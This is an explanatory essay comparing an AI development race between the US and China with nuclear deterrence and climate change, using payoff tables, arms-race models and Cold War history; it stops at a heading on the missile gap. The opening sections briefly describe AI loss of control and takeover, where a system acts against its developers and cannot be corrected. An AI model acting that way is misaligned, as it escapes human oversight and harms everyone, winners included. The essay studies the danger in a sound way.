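# Cooperation in an AI Arms Race Compared with Nuclear Deterrence and Climate Change

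## What kind of cooperation problem are AI, nuclear weapons and climate change?

Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the people involved think the technology could be very dangerous, which raises the question of whether the rivals could agree to slow down. One widespread view is that they will cooperate less than states have on other global dangers, because each thinks it might win and gain economic or military power that nobody else can challenge. Nuclear war and climate change, on this view, offer no comparable prize and plainly hurt everyone, so everyone has a reason to help prevent them.

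The prize in this argument usually comes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant mental work that people do, or from superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all such work. Definitions vary a little, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The main shared danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it, which would harm the winner of a race as well as the loser.

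Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays on the future of AI, that any AI arms-control deal would be very unstable. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", so a country only months behind might stay behind permanently. He thought climate treaties were a dramatically easier problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him and a post on nuclear weapons by the commentator Hunter Ash in order to disagree with them. Ash points out that a state can build a bomb and never fire it, and that fear of retaliation gives it a reason not to. For anyone who worries about AI takeover, building AGI is equivalent to firing the weapon, and a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with.

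In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) break the belief in a winnable race into four assumptions: (1) AGI is feasible soon; (2) whoever controls it while rivals do not gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals; (3) a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and (4) somebody else is already racing, or soon will be. The second assumption applies only if the winner controls the AGI it has built.

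### How to read a payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, is useful here because applying it requires writing down what each side stands to gain and lose. In the simplest games, two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In an AI race, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. The table below uses numbers from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to illustrate the view they oppose. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers only rank the outcomes, with higher numbers for those a player prefers.

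| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both held back.

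The four payoffs have standard names. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation (T, here 4). If both players cooperate, each gets the reward (R, 3), and if both defect, each gets the punishment (P, 2). A player who cooperates with a defector gets the sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

Joint racing in this table is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If one player switches to holding back, its payoff drops from 2 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. Some games have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than at their favorite. Meeting at either shop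 is an equilibrium, so identifying the equilibria is not enough to predict where the friends will go.

The stag hunt has the same feature, with more at stake. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. These numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997):

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
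| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The reward now exceeds the temptation, and both the temptation and the punishment exceed the sucker's payoff. If each hunter is sure the other will hunt stag, neither has any reason to cheat. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 4p to A on average, while hunting hare is worth 3 for certain. A does better by hunting stag only if p is above three quarters, so cooperation takes a good deal of trust. If each hunter thinks the other is only as likely as not to hunt stag, both can end up hunting hare even though both would prefer the stag.

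Other payoff orderings define other games. In chicken (T > R > S > P), joint defection is the worst result for both players, so each wants to defect if the other cooperates but cooperate if the other defects. In deadlock (T > P > R > S), both prefer joint defection to joint cooperation, so neither would gain from an agreement to cooperate. In harmony (R > T and S > P), cooperating is best whatever the other does.

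A single rivalry can contain several of these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios about AI safety, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Researchers disagree about which game fits the race to AGI. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ only in whether a player would rather race or hold back when its rival holds back.

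### Shared harms, exclusive prizes and finish lines

Players can gain by defecting both when they face a shared harm and when they compete for an exclusive prize, but the effects on those who cooperated are very different. A shared harm falls on all the players, whoever caused it, while an exclusive prize goes to one of them at the others' expense.

Suppose ten countries each have 10 units of money. Whatever they pay into a common fund triples, and all ten then split it equally. A country that pays in its 10 units gets back only 3 of the 30 they become, so it loses 7 and each of the others gains 3. If nobody pays, every country has 10. If everybody pays, every country has 30. If one country holds out, it ends up with 37 and each of the other nine has 27. The holdout is free riding, enjoying a benefit that others pay for. The nine have a grievance, but they are still much better off than without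 the fund.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguished free riders from foul dealers, whose defection leaves the cooperators worse off than if everyone had defected. If every country but one disarms, for example, the armed country can subjugate the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defectors in every ordinary two-player prisoner's dilemma are foul dealers in this sense, because a player who cooperates alone does worse than if both defect. The two kinds of defector can be distinguished only in larger groups. The claim about AI is that a country that defects on AI is a foul dealer, while one that defects on climate is a free rider. Cooperators have more to fear from a foul dealer, and so more reason to defect first.

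It also matters whether the contest has an end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a defined goal, and that there is no such thing as a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal. Without one, falling behind is much less frightening, because the others may catch up and the leader cannot dominate them all in the meantime. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* similarly notes that the moon landing was a clear milestone, while AI development, which is continuous and spread across the whole economy, may never have one.

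*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models an open-ended competition in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Both firms keep earning unless a disaster permanently ends their profits, which is a risk whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Either firm can pause and start again later, and each can see what the other has done and respond.

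Players in a prisoner's dilemma can have more reason to cooperate when they can respond to each other's moves. In the first experiment on the game, in 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The pair did not always defect. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, wrote that the result did not show that defecting is irrational in a game played once. He also described a strategy for games with no fixed last round: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If both players adopt it and care enough about later rounds, neither gains by deviating. If one side can end a contest by winning, however, the loser has no later round in which to punish the winner.

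### Players, gains and harms in the three cases

The nuclear players were at first the United States and the Soviet Union and are now nine nuclear-armed states. They face two decisions, whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and defection means something different in each. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the first by supposing that building costs 1 and that a state which gets the bomb before its rival can take 2 from that rival. A lone builder then gets 1 and its unarmed rival gets −2, while two unarmed states get 0 each and two armed states get −1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma with an exclusive prize. For the second decision, the essay supposes that both sides can retaliate after absorbing a strike (a secure second strike), but that striking first weakens the retaliation. Each side gets 0 if neither attacks and −4 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets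 −2 and its victim gets −5. This is a stag hunt, and even a lone attacker ends up worse off than in peace. Nuclear war hurts everyone, including countries that took no part, but a head start in building the weapons need not hurt everyone. A comparison of AI with nuclear weapons therefore depends on which decision corresponds to building AGI, and Ash objects that AGI combines the two.

Climate change has nearly 200 governments as players, and behind them the companies and households that burn fuel. A player defects by continuing to emit and leaving others to pay for emissions cuts. The defector saves money, but the warming it causes affects the whole world, itself included, though not evenly. No player gains control over the others by emitting the most. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an essay on a personal website, ranks the outcomes as a prisoner's dilemma in the short run and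 a stag hunt in the long run. The essay's reasons are that damage accumulates visibly, countries meet repeatedly, and the gains from defecting shrink as the climate worsens. This account is hopeful, and it rests on rankings chosen for illustration.

In AI the players are a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the governments of the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the two countries. Defection means developing at full speed with less safety work while the other side holds back. If the developer controls the resulting AI, it gains and its rival may end up at its mercy. If the developer loses control, both sides and everyone else suffer. Roussel and colleagues model these two outcomes separately. A safe win is worth 1, and a "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where winning brings no edge over the loser,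 to 1, where the winner takes everything. Losing control harms both players, and the harm can be greater than 1, so it may outweigh anything a state could hope to win.

People who stress the shared harm can therefore describe the same contest differently. A 2023 essay in TIME argued that one party could get ahead and win a classic arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be advanced AI itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks that preventing an AI takeover is in every country's interest, and GZERO Media (2025), reporting an interview with him, called it one of the few areas where governments might be aligned. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that Washington and Beijing both understand the danger but predicts that they will race anyway, because each is more afraid of the other getting there first. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds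 that a race can happen even if the prize is not real, as long as the people who decide whether to build AGI believe in it.

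## What does arms-race theory say about when rivals stop racing?

The oldest mathematical theory of arms races comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist best known for his work on the weather. He served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, and while there he began to write down the causes of war as a system of equations. For two countries, A and B, with arms levels x and y, the equations are:

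dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side is the speed at which each country's arms are growing. The first term on the right represents fear, with k measuring how strongly A reacts to B's arms and l how strongly B reacts to A's. The second term, which Richardson called fatigue, is how much a country's existing arms slow further growth, mainly because they cost so much. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons, or for goodwill if they are negative.

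### When Richardson's race stops

The race stops when both growth rates are zero. Solving the two equations for that point gives x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If both countries have grievances, these levels are positive only when ab > kl.

The same condition determines whether the countries reach the resting point. Suppose B adds one unit of arms. A adds k/a units, at which point its own fatigue balances the new threat, and B responds to each of those with l/b units. B's original unit has therefore led it to add another kl/(ab) units. If that number is less than 1, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race dies down; if it is more than 1, each round is larger. Formally, a small displacement from the resting point changes at rates r that solve r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0. The displacement shrinks when both rates are negative, which happens exactly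 when ab > kl.

If a = b = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 10, and both countries start with no arms, x and y stay equal because the countries are identical. Each country's growth rate is then x − 2x + 10, or 10 − x. Arms grow by 10 a year at first and by 5 a year once each side has 5, and growth stops when each has 10. If the countries are more afraid of each other, with k = l = 3, the growth rate becomes 10 + x. Each country adds 20 a year when both have 10 units and 110 a year when both have 100, and growth never stops. Halving the grievances would halve the level at which the first pair settles, but it would only slow the second pair's growth.

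Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew roughly exponentially, which he took as support for the equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that the same curve could come from arms industries inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third party. Statistical work since Richardson's has found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. The equations seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

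### Adding choice

Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations do not model rivals considering a treaty or deciding to attack, and they include no prize for winning. Prisoner's dilemma models include choices, but in the usual versions arms do not accumulate from one round to the next and rivals cannot use them.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, models two states that each choose, in every period, whether to build one more unit of arms. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attacker with at least m times as many arms as the defender wins and permanently takes over the loser. If the states are patient and want each other's territory enough, both keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit while its rival stood still. That level is the smallest whole number greater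 than 1/(m − 1). Each side stops at 1 unit if an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, at 3 units if it needs 1.5 to one, and at 11 units if it needs 1.1 to one. As m approaches 1, the race becomes permanent.

In this model, rivals can stop racing even when the winner would take the whole of the other country, as long as a sudden buildup would not bring victory. The more one side can build before the other notices, the higher the level of arms at which they stop, so both have a reason to want good monitoring. But when Fearon makes the outcome of war uncertain, two states may fight at the start because building up to a stable level would cost too much.

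Some technologies may not have such a level. Smith describes an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator about weapons with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. Such a race can settle at any of several levels of arms, and arms control might move the rivals from a high level to a low one. But the leader tends to pull further ahead, which gives weaker states a reason to look for other ways to fight. AI that helps its owner build better AI could have increasing returns.

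### The security dilemma

Even states that don't want to conquer anyone can end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard explanation. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, and those states respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

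Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most. A country that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States could cope with a temporary Soviet lead. Supporters thought that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built one first. The two groups could have disagreed about the program even if they had the same view of Soviet intentions.

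Fear can also narrow the options that a government considers. A 1903 British army memorandum compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and recommended that Britain build. Jervis notes that it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

How bad the dilemma gets depends on two variables. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to protect one's own. The second is whether anyone can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

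| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Peaceful states have to arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | Arming still alarms others, but both sides can be fairly secure |
| **They can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states can defend themselves without threatening anyone |

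Europe in 1914 came close to the top left. Leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so they armed heavily and then hurried to mobilize. They were wrong about the technology, because trenches and machine guns strongly favored the defense. Jervis argues that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been in the bottom right, the safest of the four.

AI would be in the top left if the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. The same research can serve attack and defense, and rivals have little evidence of which one a country intends. If no lead would be decisive, AI would be in the top right.

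Critics doubt that the distinctions between offense and defense can support these conclusions. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has the advantage, aggressors buy defensive weapons too, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to distinguish itself from them. In his view, states can reveal their motives safely only if offensive and defensive arms differ and neither has the advantage.

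### Threats or concessions?

A government facing an armed rival often cannot tell whether the rival is afraid or greedy, and the right policy depends on which it is. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of teaching notes based on Jervis's work, contrasts two explanations of how the wrong policy leads to war.

In the spiral model, one side punishes the other, believing this will improve its behavior. The punishment frightens or angers the other side, which becomes more aggressive. The first side concludes that it was too lenient and punishes harder, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war. The advice is therefore to conciliate. In the deterrence model, one side makes a concession, believing it will satisfy the other. The other side takes this for weakness and demands more, and when the first side finally stands firm, the other doesn't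 believe the threat. The advice is therefore to refuse demands from the start.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, standing firm is safest when the other side is an aggressor and knows it. Concessions are safer when the other side's claims are legitimate, or when it sincerely thinks they are. Concessions that add to the other side's power are riskier, because a state that can take more may come to want more. Holding back on AI development to reassure a rival would be such a concession if the rival used the time to get ahead.

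### Repeated play and the decisive round

Rivals usually meet many times, so each can respond to what the other did before. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

The arithmetic is easiest with Nash's strategy of defecting forever once the other player has defected. The earlier payoffs were 4 for defecting alone (T), 3 for joint cooperation (R) and 2 for joint defection (P). With these payoffs, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. If d is the probability of another round, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so defecting brings no net gain if d is at least one half. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). If T rises from 4 to 20, cooperation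 can last only if d is at least 17/18, or about 94 percent.

If both players know which round is last, both will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

A decisive round undermines cooperation even if nobody knows when it will come. Suppose a defector can win for good and collect 4 in every later round. The other player can no longer punish the defection, so defecting is the better choice whatever the value of d. If the attempt might fail, the player has to weigh the chance of getting 4 in every later round against the risk of getting only 2. A very patient player would then take the risk if the chance of winning were above one half. If winning brought 20 a round, a chance of about 6 percent would be enough. These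 calculations leave out the possibility that the other player wins the race that follows, which would be a reason for caution. Still, a large enough prize can end cooperation even between players who both think they will probably fail.

Cooperation can also fail by accident. If one tit-for-tat player mistakes cooperation for defection and retaliates, the other retaliates in the next round, and they can keep alternating this way. A government may have poor intelligence or misread what it sees, and its rival may be lying or may not fully control its own forces. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how well unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation reduce arms races when states face these problems.

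Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked more generally why states with no authority above them sometimes cooperate, and emphasized three conditions: the payoffs, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players. Governments can change some of these conditions. Jervis recommended inspections, which give warning of cheating, and breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one. Small steps help less if a single breakthrough could settle the contest.

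Rivals can also build trust. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who used game theory to study the end of the Cold War, argued that a state can reassure its rival with a costly signal, a concession that a state planning to exploit the other would be unwilling to make. He interpreted several of Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions as signals of this kind. The concession has to be large enough to convince the rival but small enough for an honest state to risk. A decisive prize narrows that range, because a dishonest state will give up a great deal to lull its rival if it expects to win everything afterward.

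### Who gains more, and who will be stronger later

So far the players have cared only about their own payoffs. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also care about the gap between their gains and their partners', because a partner may later become an enemy. He wrote a state's utility as its own payoff minus a penalty for falling behind, or V − s(W − V), where V is the state's payoff, W is its partner's, and s is how much the state minds the gap.

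Setting s to 1 in the earlier table turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Joint cooperation is still worth 4 and joint defection is still worth 3, because the hunters' payoffs are equal in both cases. But defecting alone, which gave the defector 3 and the other hunter 0, is now worth 6, and cooperating alone is worth −3. Any s above one third has the same effect, even though nobody's material payoffs have changed.

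Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this effect is strongest with two players and weakens quickly as the number grows, since a state that falls behind one partner may be gaining on the others. Robert Powell argued in the same year that states have reason to worry about a gap only if the other side could use it against them. If war is too destructive to be a real option, they can accept unequal gains. By both arguments, a contest between the United States and China over a technology thought to bring military dominance is close to the worst case for cooperation. Climate policy is a much better case because it involves nearly 200 governments and emissions offer little prospect of conquest.

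Agreement is also difficult because power may shift afterward. Fearon explained this problem in a 1995 article on why rational states fight, and Powell developed the argument in 2006. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 can be enjoyed today and 90 later. Each side would lose 10 by fighting, and today each has an even chance of winning everything. Fighting now is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would prefer to split the 100 evenly without fighting.

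But suppose B's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent by tomorrow. B could then expect 81 − 10 = 71 from fighting over what remains, and will not accept less. That leaves at most 19 for A. Even if B hands over all of today's 10, A can count on no more than 29, so it does better by fighting now. B would gladly promise to keep to the even split to avoid a war today, but A has no reason to believe the promise, since B would gain by breaking it once it is stronger.

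A country that expects its rival to reach AGI first cannot rely on an offer to share the benefits. The rival might be sincere, but nobody could hold it to its word once it had AGI. An agreement would have to prevent this shift in power or slow it enough for the weaker side to respond.

### Races with a prize

Smith notes that arms races have no clear start or finish line. Economists have studied races that do, in which firms compete to make a discovery and the first to succeed gets a patent. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm pays for research up front. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner, but it cannot be sure of beating the others. When more firms enter, each one spends less, yet the discovery tends to come earlier. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) also found that competition for such a prize can make firms do research faster than would be best for society.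 Each firm counts the whole prize as its gain, although part of that gain is taken from a rival who would have made the same discovery a little later.

In Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1985 model of a race without luck, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each step costs 20, and one firm is one step from the finish while the other is three steps away. The firm behind would have to spend 60, and the leader could still finish first by spending 20, so the firm behind stops and the leader can then take its time. In their 1987 model, where progress depends partly on luck, the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

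Countries in Richardson's model never drop out as firms do in patent-race models. If the patent-race models apply to AI, the race is most dangerous when the rivals are level, and a clear lead could slow both of them down. People who want one country to hold a safe lead sometimes hope for this slowdown. But while a firm that drops out of a patent race loses only the money it spent, a country that thinks it is about to lose its independence has reason to accept almost any sacrifice to keep racing, or to sabotage the leader while it still can.

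### Do arms races lead to war?

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought the arms race had made the First World War inevitable. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* offers the 1930s as a counterexample, because the problem then was that Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

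The political scientist Michael Wallace reported a much more alarming figure in 1979. In his sample of 99 serious disputes between major powers, 23 of the 28 that came during an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Other scholars soon disputed the numbers. Wallace had split the world wars into many disputes between pairs of countries, which counted a few very large wars many times, and critics could not reproduce his measure of an arms race.

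Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that researchers needed to work out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Countries that expect a war buy weapons, so an arms race may be a symptom of a quarrel that would have led to war anyway. Most specialists now accept that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races themselves cause wars. There is some evidence that nuclear weapons reduce the danger.

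### Is AI competition an arms race at all?

Wallace also defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their competition with each other. Spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this definition to AI and concluded that there is no AI arms race. One estimate put American defense spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. Doubling that would raise the budget by less than 1 percent. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

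Others have made similar objections. An article in Foreign Policy (2019) had already criticized politicians for describing competition with China in these terms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that the leading companies are trying to make a profit, and that there are so many measures of national success in AI that people can support almost any story by choosing among them carefully. Scharre has kept to his view. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the American defense budget and described an "adoption competition" among militaries to make good use of the technology.

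The spending test works well for battleships, because a navy has to buy many of them to gain an advantage. It works less well for a technology that might matter all at once. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War. If AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the share of a defense budget spent on AI is a poor measure of the danger, and it matters little that a private company is doing the work. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AGI giving such an advantage. If it would not, Scharre's description is better.

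In Richardson's model, the cost of arms such as warships eventually slows a country's building, an effect known as fatigue. Companies expect AI to make a profit, so an AI race may produce much less fatigue.

Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, in which each military may automate more of its operations just to keep up with the others, until people lose control of the fighting. He also worries that armed forces will field unsafe systems, as they have done under milder pressure. Developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

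Officials still talk about a race. Lawfare quotes US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Scharre had advised governments to avoid claims of an AI arms race because a rival that believes such claims may cut back on its own testing.

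## Did the certainty of mutual destruction make nuclear rivals cooperate?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Yet *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) estimates that countries have built more than 125,000 nuclear warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The certainty of mutual destruction therefore seems to have given rivals a strong reason to cooperate in avoiding nuclear war, but only a weak reason to cooperate in limiting how many weapons they built.

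### Building the bomb and using it

Suppose, as before, that building costs a state 1 and that a state with the bomb can take 2 from a rival without it.

| Whether to build | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each state is better off by 1 if it builds, whatever the other does. So both build, and each ends up at −1, having paid for weapons that give it no advantage. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because the bomb lets its owner take more from an unarmed rival than it costs to build. If the owner could take just half a unit, neither state would build.

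Once both rivals have nuclear weapons, each must decide whether to strike first. The earlier figures for this choice were based on the assumption that an attack weakens the victim's retaliation but doesn't prevent it.

| Whether to strike | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A strikes** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

A prefers to wait if B waits, but to strike if B strikes, because A then gets −4 instead of −5. This is a stag hunt, so peace can last without a treaty as long as each side expects the other to wait. If A thinks B will strike with probability q, waiting is worth −5q and striking is worth −2 − 2q, so A should wait unless q is above two thirds.

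A can therefore be quite suspicious of B without having reason to strike, but much less suspicion is enough when forces are vulnerable. Suppose a surprise attack destroys most of the victim's weapons, so that a lone attacker loses only 0.5 and its victim loses 8. A should then strike if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that B will. If a surprise attack could disarm B completely and leave A better off than in peace, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

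A secure second strike was therefore important. The superpowers got it by hiding missiles in submarines, burying others in concrete silos and keeping bombers ready to take off. Once each side could destroy the other's society even after the heaviest attack, they had reached mutual assured destruction. This did not take an enormous arsenal. Pentagon analysts calculated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three quarters of its industry. Another 400 would have killed about another 9 percent of the population and added almost nothing to the industrial damage.

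*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of notes on the website of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, measures instability by each side's temptation to strike first. For each side, it subtracts the damage that side could still do after absorbing a first strike from the damage it could do by striking first. It then multiplies the two differences. If each side could do 100 units of damage by going first but only 20 in retaliation, instability is 80 × 80, or 6,400. If each could still do 90 in retaliation, it is 10 × 10, or 100. The measure is zero when one side has no weapons, because the armed side then has no attack to fear. The notes therefore class the early American nuclear monopoly as stable, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

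Fewer weapons are not always safer by this reasoning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling imagined that a country needs about 10 surviving missiles to punish an attacker adequately, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. If both sides have 20 missiles, an attacker that fires one at each of its rival's can expect only 10 to survive. If both have 200, the same attack would leave about 100, and getting down to 10 would take more than 800 missiles. A treaty that cut both sides from 200 to 20 could therefore make war more likely, unless the remaining missiles were very hard to find or destroy.

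### Why crises became contests in risk

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished two uses of military force. A country can use force to seize or hold something, which requires more strength than the opponent has, or to hurt its opponent. For most of history, a country had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict its worst harm on the enemy's population. Nuclear missiles removed that requirement, so even the side losing a war can now destroy the other side's population.

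Military victory therefore stopped offering protection. Threats of all-out nuclear war also became hard to believe, because a government that carried one out would destroy its own country. Schelling argued that governments instead threaten each other with risk. A government that is unwilling to start a nuclear war on purpose can still send ships, put bombers on alert or let a local fight continue, and each step slightly raises the chance that the conflict will escalate beyond its control. The other side can respond in the same way, and the crisis lasts until one of them finds the danger unbearable. This is close to the game of chicken.

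Suppose a government values getting its way at 5, backing down at -5 and nuclear war at -100. If it expects its rival to give in at the next step, it should stand firm as long as the risk of war at that step is below about 9.5 percent. If it values war at -1,000, the limit falls to about 1 percent. A worse catastrophe makes both sides more careful, but the acceptable risk stays above zero, and a government that cares more about the dispute can accept a higher risk.

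Fear can also add to the danger. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, and knows the other thinks the same about him. Schelling asked whether two perfectly rational players could end up in a war this way.

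The most dangerous contest of this kind came in October 1962, after the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, with 25,540 that year according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). Kennedy still chose a blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The next year the two governments set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

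### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to stop the nuclear arms race came when only the United States had atomic bombs. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mines onward. It could inspect any country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishments for cheating. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system was working.

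The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before discussing controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Each proposal required the other side to make concessions first. Baruch's would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time, and the knowledge of how to make them after that. Gromyko's would have had the Americans surrender their lead and then hope for inspections. Both proposals faced the problem of shifting power that Fearon described. Historians disagree about how much either government wanted a deal. In August 1945, Stalin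 had ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech.

Only the United States had nuclear weapons in 1946, so the plan's failure is little evidence of what mutual destruction can do. It is better evidence about a race that one side is winning. The United States wanted guarantees before it gave up its lead, and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up, which it did with its first test in August 1949. The American monopoly brought no lasting control. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and although a surprising number of people in Washington supported preventive war, no president ordered one.

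### The missile gap

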